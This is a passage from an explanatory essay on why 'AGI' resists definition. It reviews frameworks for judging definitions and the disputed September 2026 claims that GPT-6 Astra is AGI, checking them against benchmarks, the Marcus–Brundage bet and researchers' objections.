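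The prestige of the term makes it harder to compromise on a definition. A company that can say it has built AGI attracts customers and investors, and a critic who rejects the label is also denying the company an achievement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned whether "AGI" is a useful term while his company raises money on the promise of building it.

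### AGI as an essentially contested concept

In the 1950s, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts that provoke this kind of dispute "essentially contested". Competent speakers go on disputing these concepts, which come mostly from politics, art and morality, because the words evaluate things as well as describe them. For example, one person may call a country democratic because its elections are fair, while another denies it because citizens have little influence between elections. They could agree on every fact about the country and still disagree about the word, because "democratic" is a term of praise and neither wants to give it up to the other side.

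*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, applies this idea to AGI. The term is one of praise, it covers many different abilities, and people revise their use of it when new cases appear. Each side also knows that others use it differently. Gallie's full account also requires the rivals to recognise a shared model example, and the paper leaves open whether AGI has one. Humans are the obvious candidate, and Chen and colleagues use them that way, but Alison Gopnik and others deny that humans have general intelligence.

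The paper predicts that more evidence about what systems can do won't by itself end the dispute, which could be true even if AGI doesn't fit Gallie's account perfectly. The prediction seems right, though a dispute about a word can end in other ways. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Some scientists still reject the definition, but textbooks changed without any new discovery about Pluto. Nobody has that kind of authority over "AGI", and even the 2025 panel would have had authority over only one contract.

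The paper therefore proposes a method for judging definitions and the claims that people base on them. A user of the method rates a definition as low, partial or high on each of five questions:

- Could competent people agree on whether a system meets it?
- Does it require breadth, across a range of tasks fixed in advance or under unfamiliar conditions?
- Does it make clear whether the system has to set its own goals?
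- Does it specify the people or other standard for comparison?
- Does it keep its meaning over time, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the results?

There is no total score, because a total would hide the differences. The user then separately records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. An author with a financial interest can still write a good definition, but anyone who relies on it should know about that interest.

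The charter's definition rates "partial" on all five questions. The contract looks worse on the separate questions about authority, because the two companies that stood to gain or lose from a verdict wrote the definition, kept it private and could change it whenever they both agreed. The panel would have improved only the certification, and the companies announced no way for outsiders to appeal.

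The paper applies the method to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a performance-based definition supports the claim. Such a definition rates low on breadth and comparison because the claimant can choose favourable tasks and people to compare against, and low on autonomy because it leaves autonomy out. The claim fails under Levels of AGI, the AGI Score and Chollet's definition. It can't be settled under the charter's definition without evidence that AI can replace workers, and people who reject the question refuse to answer yes or no.

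This shows how much depends on the definition, but the ratings are less certain. One person selected the definitions, rated them and ran the trial, and according to the paper, others still need to check whether they would reach the same ratings. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. For Chollet's definition, the paper cites a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and AI systems have since scored far higher on both that test and its successor. ARC Prize still doesn't call any of them AGI, so the verdict may be the same, but the 24% score no longer supports it.

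New evidence can therefore change whether a system counts as AGI under one definition after another. If a system someday met every serious definition, the choice between them would hardly matter. The prediction that people will keep disagreeing is most convincing for systems that meet only some definitions.

### A vague term with a clear direction

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that a vague term can still name a clear direction. People disagree about where the north of England begins, but they agree that a train from London to Newcastle is heading there. Similarly, someone unsure whether a model counts as AGI may be sure that it is closer to AGI than its predecessor of five years ago.

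Irving also argues that disagreement should grow as systems approach the boundary. To see why, suppose ability could be measured on a single scale and people's thresholds for AGI were spread evenly between 40 and 90. If a fraction q of people think a system qualifies, the chance that two people picked at random disagree about it is 2q(1 − q).

| System's ability | Share who call it AGI | Chance that two people disagree |
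|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 0% |
| 45 | 10% | 18% |
| 65 | 50% | 50% |
| 85 | 90% | 18% |
| 95 | 100% | 0% |

Nobody in this example changes their definition or behaves unreasonably. The disagreement appears when the system reaches the lowest threshold, peaks in the middle and disappears once it passes the highest. On this view, the arguments of 2026 are roughly what we should expect if AI is passing through the disputed region, and they aren't a reason to think the term is meaningless.

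These arguments are only weak evidence that AI is in that region, because people with money or prestige at stake can start one at any level of ability. The single scale is also a simplification. A model can improve enormously at mathematics and still retain nothing from one day to the next, so people who require lasting memory might deny that it is AGI for years after everyone else has accepted it. And if one model reasons better while another remembers better, it may not be clear which is closer to AGI.

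Irving's argument is strongest when people only need a direction. A safety team can prepare for more capable systems without knowing which of them will count as AGI. But the argument couldn't have made the contract workable, because the companies needed to know what day the payments would stop.

### The claim that AGI is relative to a range of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* reaches a more radical conclusion by mathematical means. It argues that the statement "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false, but undefined, until someone specifies the tasks and conditions. In the paper's notation, the complete statement is

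AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system and T is the set of tasks. The distribution μ gives the probability of drawing each task, Π measures performance, and B is the budget of time, computing power, memory and other resources. One measure of the system's generality is its average performance on tasks drawn from μ.

Suppose a system scores 95% on office tasks and 20% on household tasks, and that we call it AGI if it averages at least 80%. If nine tasks in ten are office tasks, it passes:

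0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5%

If half of them are household tasks, it fails:

0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20 = 57.5%

The budget can matter just as much. A system that needs a thousand dollars' worth of computing per invoice to match an accountant counts as general if the budget is large enough, but it is useless on a smaller one.

The paper also explains why we can't avoid the choice by requiring a system to solve *every* problem. Some problems have no general solution. For example, no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If we exclude such problems, the definition depends on which ones remain. Requiring a system to learn anything from data has a similar problem. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method does better than another when averaged over all possible patterns in the data.

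The paper is right that a claim of AGI depends on a choice of tasks, and its notation would have helped anyone drafting the contract. But "undefined" is too strong. "Tall" also depends on a comparison, since a tall child may be shorter than a short adult, but people usually understand from the context which comparison the speaker means. And if a system did well on every mix of tasks that anyone seriously proposed, we could call it AGI without choosing among them. The claim would still be relative to those proposals, but only in a very weak sense.

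Another of the paper's results is that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can destroy a system's status as AGI. How much this matters depends on what counts as small. If we score each task from 0 to 100% and replace 1% of the tasks with others, the average can change by at most one percentage point. A system that averages 87.5% would stay above 80%, and only a system close to that threshold would be at risk. But slightly rewording every task may look like a small change to a person and still make a model fail many of them.

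The paper's last result is that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in all cases, and that a system can't reliably certify itself either. The argument follows the style of Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs do. Similarly, no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it always adds correctly, but engineers have good reason to trust particular calculators because they only have to check the ones in front of them. In the same way, an expert panel with an agreed set of tasks and enough trials could have reached a well-supported verdict on one OpenAI model without a method that works for every system.

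## September 2026: the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

The AGI clause was apparently gone when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, so no expert panel had to decide whether the model was AGI. Two executives gave verdicts within four days, and researchers soon responded. Astra looked like AGI to some people who used it or read its scores, but others had criteria it hadn't met.

### Four days of announcements

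OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" at a briefing on the day of the release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra deserved the name. The AGI Society quotes him: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Brockman was less definite in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but people turned out to define this "blurry thing" differently. He expected the model before Astra, Astra or the model after it to cross "most people's AGI threshold".

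Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that OpenAI made no official declaration of AGI. Bauschard, who writes about education, takes Brockman to be making a claim about history. The first smartphone lacked many features of today's phones but still began the smartphone era, and Astra may have begun an AGI era in the same way. But the first smartphone was already a smartphone, so if the comparison holds, Astra must already be an AGI, though a primitive one. Bauschard doesn't go that far and calls it "Proto-AGI".

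Astra impressed people partly because it can operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, so in principle it can use any program a person can. In a demonstration video, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had also just scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

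On September 6, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Huang had made a similar claim in March (Fortune, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, 2026), when he defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that his September post didn't mention this standard. A stock analyst told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this remains hypothetical until somebody points to one.

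Less than two weeks before his post, Huang told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. That is a strange use of the term, because researchers call a system that matches people only at certain tasks narrow AI.

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, the Australian technology magazine Information Age reports. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that many people would look at current models and say it had arrived. These remarks are consistent, since someone can think a term is too vague to be useful and still predict how others will apply it.

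### What the speakers stood to gain

Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a threshold for Astra, and both had a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and Huang used the occasion to say 400,000 more would soon come online. OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman that AGI is a marketing term. But he told Information Age that it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money.

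Some of those who judged the claim also had something at stake. Gary Marcus has publicly bet that AGI will arrive slowly and has long been a sceptic. The consultancy Forrester, which declared that Astra is AGI, ended its article by offering clients a guidance session. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that anyone is wrong.

Investors could be seen as another set of judges, with their own money at risk. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, while shares of CoreWeave, which is closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15%. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be a good guide. He prefers inflation-adjusted interest rates.

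Halperin argues that faster growth raises interest rates by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. If investors expected growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, real rates should rise by about eight points. They have risen by three or four points since 2021 but are still far below what such growth would imply. This suggests that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy soon. It is much weaker evidence about what Astra can do, because a system might match people's abilities and still be too expensive, or take decades to spread.

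### Astra against the tests researchers had proposed

On September 10 the AGI Society, which runs a series of research conferences, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It started from the observation that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Its collection includes Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test, along with several less familiar proposals:

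- In the **Lovelace Test**, a system has to create something that its designers can't account for by the way they built it.
- In the **Piaget-MacGyver Room**, a system has to solve improvised problems with the objects in a room.
- The **Anytime Universal Intelligence Test** places a system in a series of computer-generated environments and measures how well it adapts. Its designers wanted it to work for systems of any speed and any level of intelligence.

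The Society distinguished Astra's results from those of other systems. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, it listed only evidence from earlier GPT models. It made a similar distinction for the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof therefore shows what OpenAI's research can achieve, but only the second step is direct evidence about Astra. Metaculus addresses the same concern by requiring a single unified system to meet its criteria.

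Combining the Society's evidence with the other results available gives the following picture of Astra.

| Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | Test |
|---|---|
| Passed | ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features (99.9%) |
| Fell short | ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness (62.7%), which ARC Prize thinks an AGI should also be able to manage |
| Shown only by another OpenAI system | Turing's imitation game (GPT-4.5 and GPT-5), the Lovelace Test (earlier GPT models), finding the Navier–Stokes proof (an internal model) |
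| Apparently never run on Astra | Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test, the robot college student test, Ng's Turing-AGI Test, the full AGI Score |

The last row is the longest. Astra had failed very few of the proposed tests, mainly because hardly anyone had tried them on it. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which are benchmarks of practical work, but neither has a pass mark for AGI.

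Under an all-criteria definition, Astra has to meet every item to count as AGI, so a single untested item leaves the claim unproved. Disproving the claim requires finding an item that Astra fails. In September, neither side had proved its case for most of the published lists. The safest conclusion was that nobody had shown Astra to be AGI, which is weaker than saying that it wasn't.

It was also unclear whether Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. The company published no score for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). A high score would have been more relevant to that definition than a score on puzzle games, though it wouldn't have settled the question.

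The scores of rival models raise another difficulty for the claim. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a different order on Epoch AI's index, with Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162.

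If a high general score makes a model AGI, Fable 5.1 has about as good a claim as Astra, and so does Sol on the first index. A case for Astra in particular has to rest on what set it apart, chiefly its performance on ARC-AGI-3 and its use of computers. These are impressive, but they cover a small part of what people can do.

In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization. This seems overstated for ARC-AGI-3, because the harness that produced the 99.9% score contained no strategies for the games. The worry is more reasonable for tests that OpenAI ran itself. For one coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to avoid needless files and follow the conventions of the existing code, though the company says it didn't tune these instructions to the test.

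### A yes based on written criteria

Forrester published its criteria for AGI in 2025, a year before Astra, so it could not have adjusted them to fit the result. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals by itself across domains and can learn new skills, collaborate with people and machines, and build software tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies these criteria to Astra.

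- **Tool-building:** yes. Astra wrote its own program libraries while playing unfamiliar games, without anyone asking for them.
- **Learning:** just enough. Astra improved during a game, but "the learning dies with the run".
- **Collaboration:** weak. Current models can clarify what a user wants, though unreliably, and they don't adapt to a colleague over months.

Forrester says that Astra is barely over the threshold for two of the three criteria, but still concludes that AGI is here because it divides AGI into four stages, the first of which requires much less than its full definition. A first-stage system works "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is hard to reconcile with a definition of AGI as software that acts by itself across domains. Astra probably fails the full definition. It meets the first-stage standard, but so would many systems that nobody calls general.

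Forrester's remark about learning raises the same problem as Halden, the imaginary system that forgets each conversation when it ends. But when the Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, Brockman replied that how a system remembers is a detail. He said that what matters is whether it can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, even if it does so by writing notes to itself. He added that notes had worked far better than anyone expected two years earlier.

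Levels of AGI would give credit for such notes, but the AGI Score's memory test would not. Brockman could therefore say that Astra remembers last week's work when it consults its notes, even though the test would not count this as memory.

### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) suggested a more demanding standard in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He asked whether the model could make progress on ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both men agreed that this would be strong evidence that the "general" in AGI had been achieved.

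They expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks and human experts another two. They expect the remaining four to challenge even the most proficient people. The table keeps the order of their list, which seems to match these levels.

| Task | Level | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its characters and plot | Ordinary adult | Apparently no direct test |
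| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Astra can find passages in texts much longer than a novel, which doesn't test interpretation |
| 3. Write obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | Astra makes up less than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adult | Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small and turn-based |
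| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Praise from a legal software company that tried Astra early |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a different kind of coding test |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Most proficient | Apparently none |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most proficient | Apparently none |
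| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Most proficient | AI proofs of famous problems in mathematics |
| 10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient | Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof |

Marcus wrote on September 3 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Nobody seems to have published a later count, and no ruling from the judges has appeared. So no task had officially been met by early December 2026, though that may understate what the models could do.

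The tenth task looks closest to being met. After discussions with mathematicians, Marcus and Brundage suggested a trial in which the AI would have to correctly convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas. One very hard proof doesn't meet that standard, but it makes success seem likely. Whether the ninth task has been met depends on interpretation. The Navier–Stokes solution is among the most important results in recent mathematics, but judges might say that it settled an old question without changing how scientists think.

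The words "reliably" and "without hallucinating" make some of the easier-looking tasks strict. Suppose that a model invents only one legal case in a hundred, and that a brief cites 20 cases. If the errors are independent, the chance that a brief contains at least one invented case is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A lawyer who did this in nearly one brief out of five would soon be in trouble.

The creative tasks seem furthest away. *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's review of earlier predictions, considers a far lower standard than an Oscar. The AI must turn a one-paragraph request into a two-hour story game as good as the trashiest ones sold on the games store Steam. In August the forecaster thought a model with a good harness could probably do it.

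### Is eight out of ten a fair pass mark?

The bet avoids a problem that has kept the Metaculus questions open. The judges are supposed to ask whether AI *could* do each task with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task therefore doesn't count as failed just because no company bothered to try it, as may have happened with Montezuma's Revenge. The rules also allow some tailoring to each task but not ten completely separate systems, and the judges have to decide the cases in between.

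To pass, a system must do eight of the ten tasks. Three of them call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, so a system has to do at least one of those three. Practically every human being would fail, and so would a model that understood every film and novel, mastered every game, wrote perfect briefs and programs, and formalised any proof, because it would have done only seven tasks.

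Forrester objects to the list for this reason, as did a commenter on the original post. Several of the tasks seem closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Roytburg obscures this in his article by presenting the whole list, including the screenplay, as things a well-educated adult can do, whereas Marcus and Brundage place such feats at the limit of human ability.

Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the debate from the AGI Score, which Marcus helped to write, to his harder bet. The dates weaken that charge, because the bet is ten months older than the AGI Score and its tasks come from essays Marcus wrote in 2023 and 2024. He didn't invent a new test when Astra appeared. But he has now endorsed two standards that can give different results. A system could score 100% on the AGI Score without writing a great book. The bet excludes physical tasks and includes no requirement for working memory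 or musical judgment.

Marcus and Brundage designed the bet to test a forecast, and its odds show how confident Brundage was. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the winner choosing the charities that receive the money. Such odds are favourable to Brundage only if his chance of winning is above

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

At one point, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. Related forecasts on the same page gave a 99% chance that an AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030, and a 90% chance that one would be able to convert arbitrary proofs. The later deadline explains part of the difference. The rest is to be expected when some items on a list are much less likely than others.

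### Why four researchers were not persuaded

**Marcus** admired Astra. He has argued for nearly ten years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra writes down the rules of a game in symbols and reasons with them. But he doubted its robustness. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received early access.

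Marcus was much harsher about Huang's post. Forrester quotes his complaint that it contained "no evidence and no definitions". He also accused Huang of trying to decide a scientific question "by corporate fiat". These criticisms would hold even if a later test proved Huang right, because the post gave readers no reason to believe him.

Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This resembles Chollet's condition about easy tasks. One example would prove Walsh's point, but he didn't give one, so his remark was a prediction. It was plausible because earlier models often had such gaps.

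Walsh also thought that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general. This is a strong objection to using any fixed benchmark as proof, but a weaker one to a long test by a human judge, who can switch between jokes, geometry and office work to check for suspected weaknesses.

**Ben Goertzel**, who helped to popularise the term AGI, had used Astra. He told Musser that it did only things he could do on his own, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark doesn't imply that Astra had reached human level, because a system that does only things Goertzel can do, such as a pocket calculator, may still be unable to do many other things that he can.

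Creativity is the better argument, though Astra's mathematics counts somewhat against it. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 246 apart. A mathematician recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. Goertzel could reply that improving an existing bound takes less originality than finding a new kind of question, but most people don't meet that standard either.

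Joscha Bach objected that an intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer the simplest query. The evidence from Astra is mixed. It usually needed fewer actions than people did in ARC Prize's games, so it learned efficiently once a game began, but it had already been through the largest training run in OpenAI's history. Astra is far less efficient than a person if that training counts as part of learning, but it compares much more favourably if the training is treated as something closer to human evolution.

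Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, questioned the definitions too. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at which tasks, and with what tools and memory. She told Information Age that Astra hasn't achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition by which to judge it. But without such a definition, no one could show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her reason would only support the conclusion that the question can't be answered yet.

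### How many people think AGI has arrived

Altman said "many people" would call current models AGI, and Brockman predicted that models would soon pass most people's threshold. A survey could check these claims about opinion, but no pollster seems to have asked the public, or a representative group of researchers, whether AGI already exists.

Polls in autumn 2026 covered related subjects. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. People could have that concern about existing or future AGI, so the figure doesn't show whether they thought Astra was AGI. On November 21, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The question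 was in the future tense, although AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem two months earlier.

Earlier surveys asked experts when machines would reach certain abilities, not whether they already had. The claim that many people think AGI is here therefore relies on individuals who have said so publicly, such as Brockman, Huang, Chen and colleagues, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. Their statements show that some informed people hold this view, but nobody knows whether 5% or 50% of researchers agree.

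A useful survey would have to separate opinions about AI from opinions about the word. Pollsters could ask half the sample whether AGI has arrived, and the other half whether any AI system can do almost every intellectual task that a well-educated adult can. With 500 people in each half and answers near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 6 percentage points

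A larger gap would show that the wording was affecting the answers. A poll is the obvious way to find out whether a model has crossed most people's threshold for AGI, but it couldn't settle whether Astra is AGI. Turing likewise thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by opinion poll.

### Whether later models changed anyone's verdict

OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were out by the end of November. Both beat GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness but fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and ARC Prize still didn't call any model AGI.

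None of the four researchers appears to have withdrawn his objection by early December. A few more points on a benchmark gave them little reason to, since Marcus had asked for robust performance on open-ended tasks and Bach for learning from much less data. The autumn's mathematics, which included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is a bigger challenge to Goertzel's claim that AI lacks a creative spark. It also strengthens the case for the ninth Marcus–Brundage task.

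People who had already said yes had no reason to change their minds either, since a stronger model meets any performance threshold that a weaker one has passed. Of the standards in this dispute, Walsh's would be the quickest to apply, because anyone with access to a model can look for a task that an eight-year-old can do and the model can't. The Marcus–Brundage judges may not decide until months after the end of 2027.
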